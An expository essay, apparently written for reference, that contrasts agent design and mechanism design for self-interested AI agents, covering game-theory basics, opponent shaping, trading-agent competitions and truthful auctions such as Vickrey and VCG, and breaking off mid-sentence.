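# Agent design and mechanism design for self-interested AI agents

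## Two design problems in one game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Auctions, price wars and elections are examples, and people increasingly use software to take part in them on their behalf. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of economic theory, lists automated bidders in advertising, pricing algorithms and agents based on language models among the new participants. Such an agent acts for a deployer, the person or organisation that chooses and instructs it, receives its gains and bears its losses.

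When agents from several deployers interact, one can design an agent or the rules of the interaction. Agent design means choosing how one agent makes decisions under fixed rules. Mechanism design means choosing the rules so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. The two kinds of designer use the same concepts but can recommend opposite things for the same two players.

### The parts of a game

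A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs. The payoff $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$, also called utility, is a number that measures how good the result is for player $i$ when player $i$ takes action $a_i$ and everyone else takes actions $a_{-i}$. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions. When the players meet only once and choose at the same time, a strategy is either a single action or a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities.

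A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against given choices of the others. Usually a player can only guess at those choices, so the University of Waterloo's *Crash Course on Game Theory* (2025) defines the best response as the choice $a_i$ that maximises the expected payoff $\sum_{a_{-i}} u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\,p_i(a_{-i})$, where $p_i(a_{-i})$ is the probability that player $i$ assigns to the others choosing $a_{-i}$.

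*Decisions with Multiple Agents*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alberta, gives the example of a candy seller who can ask the full price of 4 dollars, or 2 dollars from a customer who joins a mailing list. The candy costs 1.50 to make and is worth 5 to the buyer, and a name on the list earns the seller ten cents even if the customer then doesn't buy. The seller's best response depends on what the buyer will do. If the buyer will buy, it is the full price, which makes a profit of 2.50 rather than 0.60. If the buyer will refuse, it is the discount, which is better by ten cents. The buyer does better by buying at either price. Buying is therefore a dominant strategy, which is one that is at least as good as any other whatever the other players do. It is also strictly dominant, because it is better in every case. The seller can therefore expect the buyer to buy, and charge the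 full price.

Most games have no dominant strategy, so theorists use the Nash equilibrium instead, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest. *AI Mediators* (2025), which studies how rational stakeholders would design the agents that act for them, gives the usual definition, in which a profile $a^*$ is an equilibrium if $u_i(a^*) \ge u_i(a'_i, a^*_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $a'_i$. This means no player gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium condition gives weak guidance, since a game can have several equilibria. In another of the Alberta examples, a maker of game consoles and a maker of games each pick a disc format. If both pick DVD they get 9 each, if both pick CD they get 5 each, and both lose if the formats differ. Both picking DVD is an equilibrium and so is both picking CD, although both firms would prefer the DVD equilibrium.

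Comparing outcomes for the whole group requires a further measure, usually social welfare, which is the sum of all parties' payoffs. Social welfare is 18 with DVDs and 10 with CDs.

A mechanism designer has to separate what happens in a game from how much each player likes it, and a payoff combines the two. The rules determine only what happens. Theorists call them the game form, a function $g$ from everyone's actions to an outcome. An electoral system, for example, is a game form that maps any set of ballots to a winner and doesn't specify which candidates the voters prefer. Adding each player's payoff for every outcome turns the game form into a game, so the same electoral system is a different game when the voters have different preferences.

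### The textbook distinction

Many computer scientists know the distinction from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes two uses of game theory. Agent design uses it to analyse an agent's options and compute the expected payoff of each, assuming the other agents also play well. Mechanism design uses it to define the rules of a multi-agent environment so that the collective good is greatest when each agent does what is best for itself. In their course material *Game Theory*, Lazebnik and Hasegawa-Johnson (2019) define agent design more briefly as "determining the best strategy for a rational agent in a given game". The University of Waterloo course *Multiagent Systems* presents the two problems as the questions "Given a game, what should rational agents do?" and "Given rational agents, what sort of games should we design?"

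The word "given" changes places between those two questions, and a little notation makes the exchange exact. An agent designer who works for player $i$ holds the rules $g$ fixed, along with a forecast $s_{-i}$ of how the others will play, and chooses one strategy:

$$\max_{s_i}\; u_i\big(g(s_i, s_{-i})\big)$$

A mechanism designer chooses nobody's strategy. What this designer holds fixed is a theory of how agents choose. Call it $E$: for any rules $g$ and payoffs $u$, $E(g,u)$ is the set of actions that the designer expects to see. The designer then chooses the rules:

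$$\max_{g \in G}\; W\big(g(E(g,u))\big)$$

Here $G$ contains the rules that the designer is able to put in force, and $W$ measures how good an outcome is.

The designer needs both $G$ and $E$ before comparing any two sets of rules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, likewise first delineates the feasible mechanisms and then specifies the equilibrium criterion that will predict behaviour. The choice of $E$ matters because, as the economist Hal Varian (1995) warned in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, the right design depends critically on the model of the participants' behaviour, so rules that are excellent for one kind of player may be poor for another. $W$ need not be social welfare. It can also be one seller's profit, so a "desired outcome" may not be good for the other participants.

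With a single agent, the mechanism designer's problem is familiar to machine-learning engineers. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and a program learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats this as mechanism design for one agent. With several agents, the designer has to consider an equilibrium among them instead of one agent's optimum.

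### One dilemma, two answers

Suppose that the agents of two companies, A and B, draw on the same online database. To cooperate is to keep to an agreed limit on requests. To defect is to exceed the limit, which brings the defector more data and slows the service for the other. The payoffs, A's first, are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
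| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first problem is the agent designer's. If the designer works for A, defection is the better choice whatever B does, since it brings A 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Forecasting B's behaviour does not help. If B cooperates with probability $p$, A expects $2p$ from cooperating and $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from defecting, which is 1 more for every $p$. Defection is therefore strictly dominant. B's designer reasons in the same way, so both agents defect and each gets 1. Social welfare is 2, whereas mutual cooperation would have given 4.

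This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. The agent designer has made no mistake, because in a single encounter under these rules, an agent that cooperates gets less for its deployer than one that doesn't, whatever the other agent does.

Now suppose the database operator is a mechanism designer who can charge a fine $f$ for every defection. A still expects $2p$ from cooperating, but now expects $1 + 2p - f$ from defecting. Cooperating is better exactly when $f > 1$, again for every $p$.

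| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − *f* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *f*, 0 | 1 − *f*, 1 − *f* |

With a fine of 1.5 for defecting, A gets 2 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting if B cooperates, and 0 from cooperating and −0.5 from defecting if B defects. Cooperation is strictly dominant for both agents, and social welfare rises to 4. The threat of the fine is enough to prevent defection, so neither agent ever pays it.

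A fine that is too small is worse for the players than none. With a fine of 0.5, defection remains dominant, so both agents defect and pay, and each company ends up with 0.5 instead of 1. At exactly 1, the players are indifferent and all four combinations are equilibria. A reward above 1 for cooperating would also make cooperation dominant, but the operator would have to pay it to both players in every encounter, spending more than 2 to raise welfare by 2. The usual formalism rules out such a reward. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), for example, a player's payoff is $u_i + m_i$, its valuation of the outcome plus a transfer of money. The transfers may not add up to more than zero, so the designer can take money out of the game or move it between players but cannot add any.

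The fine changes the game form, so that exceeding the limit now leads to a different outcome. Each company still values data, speed and money as it did before, and changing those preferences would be a different remedy. The operator has to be able to detect defections and impose the fine, and it has to know that the gain from defecting is 1, or at least know an upper limit on it. If it catches only half of the defections, the expected fine is $f/2$, so $f$ has to exceed 2.

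Agent design still matters under the new rules. A's designer solves the same maximisation problem as before, but the solution is now to cooperate. An agent hard-coded to defect incurs the fine.

### What self-interest means for software

A payoff of 2 benefits the deployer, not the program. An agent is self-interested if it chooses according to its own or its deployer's payoff and gives others' payoffs no weight of their own. Calling an agent self-interested implies nothing about its deployer's character. An agent that buys vaccines for a charity is self-interested in this sense if it bargains for the charity alone. Self-interested agents can also cooperate, as the example of the fine showed.

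A single firm that runs twenty warehouse robots can program them all to maximize the group's total output, so that one robot waits whenever its waiting helps the group. Nobody has this power over agents that different companies have built for different ends. A rule-maker can only set rules under which each agent, pursuing its own payoff, does what the rule-maker wants.

Varian thought the theory might suit software better than people. Critics had long objected to the "hyper-rational" players of game theory, but a program with enough computing power might really be one. He also noticed a problem that human bargainers mostly escape. A purchasing agent must know its owner's preferences to be useful, such as the most the owner would pay, and a seller who learns that figure can demand exactly that price and leave the buyer with no gain from the purchase. Theorists call what an agent privately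 knows about itself its type. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, an AI agent's report of its type may be a bid, a claimed preference, a declared capability or a self-assessed level of confidence.

An agent can also serve its deployer badly. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose information and actions it cannot control. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies the idea to systems of AI agents. In its account, the mechanism designer can be either the human who puts the system together or a higher-order AI agent that writes the rules by which the others coordinate.

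Self-interest is therefore an assumption about behaviour, and for a language model it needs checking. A bidding program of the 1990s maximised a payoff because its programmer wrote it to do so, but an agent that learned its behaviour from data may contain no such instruction. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes how this changes the theory, with a learning system of known architecture replacing the utility maximiser with given preferences.

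### From Hurwicz to Rosenschein and Zlotkin

Mechanism design began in economics with Leonid Hurwicz. Amid a debate over whether central planning or markets could better run an economy, he wanted a framework for comparing the two with each other and with untried systems. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, early work in this framework dealt largely with how much information and computation mechanisms required and left incentives aside.

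Hurwicz brought incentives into mechanism design in a 1972 paper. Rules are incentive compatible if it is in each participant's own interest to report their type truthfully, as it is in some auctions. Hurwicz proved in the same paper that, in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism that leaves every participant at least as well off as staying out can guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

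The approach was new because it reversed the usual direction of reasoning. In *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, a reprint of a lecture Hurwicz published in 1973, Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) observed that economists traditionally treat the economic system as given, and proposed treating its structure as the unknown. Later writers call this "inverse game theory" or, in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), game theory run in reverse.

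The idea reached AI in the early 1990s. Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms*, credit Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein (1991) and above all Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, who in 1994 called the object of design "rules of encounter". Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined hand-held digital assistants from rival manufacturers, each trying to arrange its owner's appointments. The manufacturers would not share their agents' strategies, but their engineers could meet as a standards committee and agree on the protocol by which the agents made deals. The engineers might want the protocol to be efficient, and stable in the sense that no agent gains by departing from its strategy. They would also want it to require little computation so that it could run on a small processor, a requirement that had mattered much less to game theorists.

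Parkes and colleagues point out that mechanism design can benefit the agents themselves, because whoever writes the rules can make the agents' decision problem easy. AI researchers ordinarily take a hard decision problem as given and try to build an agent clever enough to solve it.

### Where the positions part

The fine resolves the dilemma only if someone can impose it. The operator of a shared database can, because it sees every request and can cut off a company that refuses to pay. But when two agents working for deployers in different countries meet on the open internet, there may be no one with authority over both, which leaves only the agent designer's solution. Who can set and enforce the rules depends on the institutions around the agents, which a payoff table doesn't show.

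AI agents might also not play as $E$ predicts. Under the fine, cooperation is dominant for a player that picks the larger payoff. But a language model might cooperate without any fine or keep defecting despite one, and a learning agent might need many rounds of losses to discover the fine. If so, only experiments that vary both the model and the rules can show how much each contributes to the result.

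Two further positions arise because people build AI agents and pick them. Economists take human preferences as given because they can do little to change them, but a developer who trains an agent might change its preferences and leave the rules as they are. Deployers are also players. If B's company adjusts its agent in response to the one A's company has deployed, then picking an agent is itself a move in a larger game, which *AI Mediators* calls a meta-game. The best agent to pick may then not be the one that plays each encounter best.

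## The case for designing the agent

A company that sends an agent into an advertising auction did not write the auction's rules and usually cannot change them. The same is true of a trader on an exchange, or a traveller whose software books hotel rooms. They do control how their own agents play. A deployer can therefore act on advice about agent design today, without anyone's permission, whereas changing the rules requires the consent of whoever runs the market, and perhaps of competitors too.

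Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers who study learning among several agents were pursuing different goals without saying which. They distinguished five. Some researchers use learning to compute equilibria, some describe how people learn, and some ask which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. A fourth group wants the parts of one jointly controlled system to learn to work together. The fifth asks the agent designer's question, which is how a single agent should act to earn a high payoff among agents with goals of their own. This group measures success by the agent's payoff against a stated class of opponents, not by whether play settles into an equilibrium. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that, for AI researchers, the subject is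 broader than game theory can usefully frame.

### What an agent can guarantee

Game theory is most useful to the agent designer in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent that makes each throw with probability 1/3 is equally likely to win, lose or draw whatever the opponent throws, so its expected payoff is 0 even if the opponent knows the probabilities. No strategy can guarantee a higher expected payoff, because every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against an opponent who randomises in the same way.

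The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Each such game has a value $v$ with

$$\max_{s_1}\min_{s_2} u_1(s_1,s_2) \;=\; \min_{s_2}\max_{s_1} u_1(s_1,s_2) \;=\; v$$

The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee, whatever player 2 does. The right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. Because the two are equal, an agent that plays a maximising strategy gets at least $v$ on average against any opponent, without having to forecast the opponent's play. In these games the maximising strategies are also the equilibrium strategies. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) credits this property for the superhuman poker programs of the last decade.

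The guarantee no longer holds when the players' interests partly coincide. An equilibrium strategy then protects a player only if the others play the same equilibrium. In the disc-format game, a firm that picks DVD still loses if the other picks CD. An agent can still work out its security level, the highest expected payoff it can secure against any opponent, but this may be far less than it could get.

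Even in a zero-sum game, a guarantee may be less than a deployer wants. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy that earns 0 on average against everyone also earns 0 against an opponent who always throws rock. Shoham and colleagues, half in jest, cite the 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto, whose winner said he read his competitors' minds. They say that equilibrium players never win these events, but they expect two players who face each other for long enough to drift towards the equilibrium, especially if both are computer programs.

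### The traveller's dilemma

How much an agent can lose by assuming optimal opponents is easiest to see in the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a value. Both receive the lower of the two claims, except that if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 dollars more and the higher claimant 2 dollars less. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a small version with claims from 2 to 5 dollars. One player's payoffs are:

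| | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 4 | Other claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Claim 3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Claim 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Claim 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Claiming 4 is never worse than claiming 5, and it is better if the other player claims 4 or 5, so a rational player drops 5. If both players drop it, the last column disappears, and 3 is then never worse than 4 and sometimes better. Once 4 is also gone, 2 beats 3 in every remaining case. Both players therefore claim 2 and get 2 each.

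Each step is sound if both players reason this way and each knows that the other does. But if the opponent claims 5, a claim of 2 earns 4, the worst of the four possible results, while a claim of 4 earns 6. The agent does not need to be certain what the opponent will claim. If the opponent claims 5 with probability $p$ and 2 otherwise, a claim of 4 earns $6p$ on average and a claim of 2 earns $2 + 2p$, so claiming 4 is better whenever $p$ exceeds one half.

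The right claim therefore depends on something about the opponent that isn't in the payoff table. The sensible claim is 2 if the opponent is one of the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, because all of them defect in unmodified one-shot dilemmas.

### Modelling an opponent at limited risk

The oldest way to learn such a fact is to count an opponent's past moves. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, an agent treats the frequency of each past move as the probability that the opponent will play it next, then plays a best response. If an opponent has thrown rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper, the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to rock, 0.4 to paper and 0.2 to scissors. Paper then has an expected payoff of 0.2, scissors 0 and rock −0.2, so the agent throws paper.

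A best response to a model of an opponent is fragile. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that the agent keeps playing paper can switch to scissors and win every round. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) points out that even an opponent who changes nothing may beat the agent if the model was inaccurate. As a remedy, it describes the restricted Nash response, in which the agent prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy.

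Suppose the model of a rock-paper-scissors player is "always rock". Solving the modified game for different values of $p$ gives three strategies:

| Weight on the model | Agent's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* below 1/3 | each throw 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| *p* from 1/3 to 2/3 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *p* above 2/3 | always paper | 1 | 1 |

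The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. The trade-off can be much better in larger games. Li and Huang worked with Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to search completely. They measured a strategy's exploitability, which is the amount a perfect adversary could win from it beyond the value of the game. Against one opponent who strayed from equilibrium at many decision points, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ got 46% of the gain of a full best response with only 6% of the full best response's exploitability.

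Li and Huang's own agent chooses $p$ as it plays. It first waits for statistical evidence that the opponent departs from equilibrium, then builds a cautious model from the confirmed departures. Before using a new strategy, it computes how much the strategy would lose to the worst possible opponent and discards it if the loss exceeds a budget set by the user. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot make its expected loss exceed the budget. The agent gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that held back until it had enough evidence for a full response. Li and Huang found no breach of the budget in 36,000 audited hands.

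These results depend on the game being zero-sum, having two players and being small enough for an exact worst-case calculation. Few markets meet these conditions. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a generalisation to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players.

Shoham and colleagues had proposed a similar standard for any learning agent. It should earn close to the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents, never fall much below its security level against the rest, and do well against copies of itself. This standard is more useful to a deployer than equilibrium because it specifies what the agent will earn and against whom.

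### Influencing what others learn

Opponents also learn, and what they learn depends on how the agent plays. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is strictly dominant for the row player. But if the row player always chooses Down, an attentive column player learns to answer Left, and the row player gets 2 per round. If the row player keeps choosing Up instead, the column player learns to answer Right, and the row player gets 3.

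A no-regret learner, which aims to do about as well as the best single fixed choice in hindsight, would never teach this way. If the column player's moves are held fixed, Down would have given a payoff 1 higher in every round. Shoham and colleagues note that, for the same reason, the no-regret standard prescribes permanent defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even against an opponent who would have cooperated in return.

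Opponent shaping builds teaching into the agent's learning rule. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method, known as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters that determine two agents' behaviour, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats its opponent as fixed and adjusts $\theta_1$ in whatever direction raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent looks one step ahead. It expects the opponent to change its parameters by $\Delta\theta_2$, a small step in the direction that raises $V_2$, and so it tries to raise

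$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \;\approx\; V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The last term is the value to agent 1 of the opponent's next learning step. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, agent 1 can steer that step by changing its own behaviour.

Foerster and colleagues tested the LOLA learning rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 per round, while another naive learner averaged −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent averaged −1.04, while a naive learner averaged −1.54. A deployer choosing between the two rules would therefore do better with LOLA whichever rule the other agent used. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then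 copies the other player's last move.

The original LOLA method has two weaknesses. First, it needs access to the opponent's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to disclose. Foerster and colleagues tested agents that instead estimated the parameters from observed play, in a game where taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player. The share of coins agents took that were their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%. Second, LOLA assumes a naive opponent, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) calls them "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

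*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) drops the built-in assumptions about how an opponent learns. Its agents, small sequence models, played half of their training games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to work out their opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. This left them open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to push it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, the pressure each put on the other led them to cooperate. Agents that trained only against other learners, or that knew from the start whom they were facing, ended in mutual defection.

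These experiments are good evidence that agent design alone can sometimes produce cooperation, because the rules did not change. But Weis and colleagues set up the training of both players, while a deployer sets up the training of only one.

The effect also occurs with language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on repeated games. In a prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 each per round. The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper, which updated its parameters only after observing its opponent learn over several episodes. The shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting, so its learning left it well below its security level, which is the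 failure Shoham and colleagues wanted designers to rule out.

Shaping helped both players in a stag hunt, where hunting a stag brings the largest reward but only if both players do it, and hunting a hare brings a smaller, safe one. Ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, mostly by hunting hares, whereas both players averaged 3.96 when one was a shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and games with two moves per player and no conversation, so the size of the effect in a real negotiation is unknown. Still, a deployer whose agent keeps learning from its dealings with strangers has reason to worry about what those strangers are teaching it.

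### What the trading-agent competitions taught

The Trading Agent Competition, an annual tournament that began in 2000, let researchers study agent design under fixed rules over a longer period. Eight programs played travel agents, each with eight clients who had their own preferred dates and tastes. The programs bought flights and hotel rooms and traded entertainment tickets in 28 simultaneous auctions. A program's score was the value of its clients' trips minus its spending. Bidding was hard because a flight was worthless without a room for every night of the stay, and a room's price was unknown until its auction closed.

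The organisers changed the rules between tournaments, and the entrants had to adapt. In 2000, flight prices had no upward trend, so most programs waited until near the end of the game to buy. For 2001 the organisers made prices drift upwards, and some finalists then bought all their flights within about a minute.

The surprise winner in 2001 was livingagents, which beat its closest rival, ATTac from AT&T Research, by 3,670 points to 3,622. ATTac predicted hotel prices by machine learning and revised its bids throughout the game. livingagents chose its trips at the start, using average hotel prices from earlier rounds. It immediately bought the flights and bid high enough for rooms that it was very likely to get them, then stopped monitoring the hotel auctions. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002) explains that most of the other programs avoided rooms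 that were becoming expensive, which kept prices low and steady for everyone, including a program that didn't track them. If all eight programs had played like livingagents, hotel prices would have soared and most trips would have lost money. The margin was also small enough that correcting for luck in the draw of clients would put ATTac first.

In 2002 the University of Michigan's entry, Walverine, showed that an equilibrium can also be a good forecast, even when it guarantees the agent nothing. Most teams predicted hotel prices by averaging past ones. Walverine instead calculated, without using past prices, the prices at which the expected demand of all 64 clients would match the 16 rooms in each hotel each night. *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) found this method as accurate as ATTac's machine learning and more accurate than any other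 entrant's method.

An agent's score depended on more than its forecasts, though. Better predictions raised scores in controlled games between versions of Walverine, but Walverine finished fifth in the 2002 final. The winner, Cornell University's whitebear, used historical averages for its opening predictions, and its designers had improved it through extensive experiment and tuning.

### Good agents, poor joint results

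The main objection to designing the agent is that well-designed agents can still produce a poor result together, as the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma do. *Trading agents competing* (Wellman, Cheng and colleagues, 2003) compared the outcomes of the 2002 travel game tournament with the best allocation a central planner could have found with full knowledge of every client. The finalists achieved 89.1% of that optimum. Dividing the rooms and tickets equally among the eight programs, and letting each assign its share to its clients, would have achieved 95.2%.

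That comparison is somewhat favorable to equal division, because all the programs drew their clients from the same distribution and so had little to gain from trading rooms. Better agents improved the joint result up to a point. Efficiency rose from 67.0% in the qualifying round to 89.1% in the final, as teams improved their programs and weaker entrants dropped out.

Past that point the two can conflict. A buyer shades its bid by offering less than a room is worth to it, in the hope of a lower price. In games between copies of Walverine, the equilibrium was for each copy to shade with probability 0.11. Compared with a market in which nobody shaded, this raised each copy's score by 53 points but lowered social welfare, which also counts the seller's income, by 46. The buyers would have averaged 3,339 points instead of the equilibrium's 3,209 if all of them had always shaded, but a buyer scores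 higher by bidding honestly when many others shade.

The agent designer replies that no single deployer can fix this, even one that knows the joint result is poor. If company A alone keeps to the database's request limit, it only makes itself worse off. Wellman and colleagues note that bidding programs that reproduce the equal division of rooms would be easy to write, but every team would have to enter one, and each team decides only about its own.

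Shaping is a partial exception. In the stag hunt, one agent used it to move both players to the better equilibrium. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the same technique took nearly all of the other player's payoff, and a deployer that counts only its own payoff has no reason to object to that.

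## The case for designing the rules

Whoever runs an interaction can make it unprofitable for agents to exploit each other. They don't need to persuade deployers to care about one another or inspect the agents that deployers send.

The case for designing the rules is strongest when the agents come from unrelated developers. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* describes a building in which agents from different vendors act for occupants, owners and operators. Agents join and leave, and nobody can assume that they share a goal. If a good result depends on every developer having built a considerate agent, one inconsiderate agent is enough to spoil it. Well-behaved agents still help, in this account, but "no polity has ever relied on good character alone". Rules apply to every agent that enters the building, including those built later.

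Good rules can also simplify each agent's decision, sometimes so much that the agent doesn't need to think about the others. The standard example is an auction.

### The second-price auction

Suppose a cloud provider has one block of computing time to sell, and the agents of companies A, B and C value it at 10, 7 and 4. The provider wants the block to go to the company that values it most, but only the companies know their values. If the provider gives the block for free to whoever reports the highest value, every agent will exaggerate. If the winner pays its own bid, as in a first-price auction, an agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so every agent will bid less than its value. A would like to bid just over 7, but it doesn't know that B values the block at 7.

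In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a remedy, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. A cannot do better with a different bid, because any bid above 7 wins at the same price and any bid below 7 loses the block. B could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then lose 3 by paying 10 for a block it values at 7. C would lose 6 in the same way.

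The same proof works for any number of bidders. Let $v$ be a bidder's value and $p$ the highest bid among the others. The bidder wins if it bids more than $p$, and then gains $v - p$, which doesn't depend on its own bid. If $v$ is above $p$, winning is profitable, and a bid of $v$ wins. If $v$ is below $p$, winning would bring a loss, and a bid of $v$ avoids it. If the two are equal, winning and losing are both worth 0. Bidding $v$ is therefore at least as good as any other bid for every possible $p$, which makes it a dominant strategy. The proof holds even if the other bidders don't bid honestly or sensibly.

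### Two grades of truthfulness

Besides the messages and the outcome rule in Hurwicz's definition, a mechanism that uses money needs a rule for payments. In a direct mechanism, the message is a report of the participant's type. Here the type is a valuation $v_i$, which assigns a value $v_i(a)$ to every outcome $a$. Write $f$ for the outcome rule and $p_i$ for what participant $i$ pays. The mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if

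$$v_i\big(f(v_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(f(v'_i, v_{-i})\big) - p_i(v'_i, v_{-i})$$

for every participant, every true type $v_i$, every false report $v'_i$ and every set of reports $v_{-i}$ from the others. The second-price auction meets this condition.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker because it requires the inequality to hold only on average, when the others report truthfully and their types come from a probability distribution that everyone knows.

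The first-price auction illustrates what this kind of reasoning requires of an agent. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* analyzes an auction with two bidders, Alice and Bob, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose Bob bids half his value. If Alice bids $x$, up to 1/2, she wins with probability $2x$. If her value is $a$, her expected gain is $2x(a-x)$, which is largest at $x = a/2$. So when one bidder bids half their value, the other's best response is to do the same. These strategies form a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible on average given the distribution of the others' types. With $n$ bidders, each bids $(n-1)/n$ of their value in equilibrium. To bid well, Alice has to know how many rivals she has, how their values are distributed and that they reason as she does.

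### The revelation principle

A designer can insist on truthful reports without giving up any outcome that other rules could achieve in equilibrium. By the revelation principle, if any mechanism produces certain outcomes in equilibrium, then some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes and payments with truthful reporting as an equilibrium. This holds for both dominant-strategy and Bayesian equilibria.

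The proof starts from the original mechanism, in which a participant of type $v_i$ sends the message $s_i(v_i)$ in equilibrium, and constructs a new one. Participants report their types to the new mechanism, which computes the messages $s_i(v_i)$ and applies the original rules to them. A participant who lies causes it to send a message that some other type would have sent. The participant could have sent that message in the original mechanism and wouldn't have gained by it, so they don't gain by lying.

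For the two-bidder first-price auction, the construction gives a program that takes Alice's and Bob's reported values and bids half of each on their behalf. Truthful reporting is now an equilibrium, but only a Bayesian one. If Alice's value is 0.8 and she knows that Bob will report 0.2, she does better to report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4.

The principle lets designers confine their search to truthful direct mechanisms. It also makes impossibility proofs manageable, because if no truthful direct mechanism can reach a goal, no other mechanism can either. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* adds the condition that each agent's equilibrium message must depend only on its own type. If agents know one another's types and adapt their messages to them, the construction may fail.

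### Charging each agent for the harm it causes

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea to almost any joint decision. The designer wants the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total value, but has to rely on reported values to find it.

Suppose the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and pays each agent the sum of the others' reported values for that outcome. Agent $i$ ends up with $v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*)$, which is the total the mechanism maximises when $i$ tells the truth. A lie can only make the mechanism maximise a different total, so it cannot leave $i$ better off.

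These payments would bankrupt the designer. But the designer can subtract from each payment any amount that agent $i$'s own report doesn't affect, because such an amount cannot change which report is best for $i$. Edward Clarke's choice was the highest total that the others could have reached if $i$ had stayed away. Agent $i$ then pays

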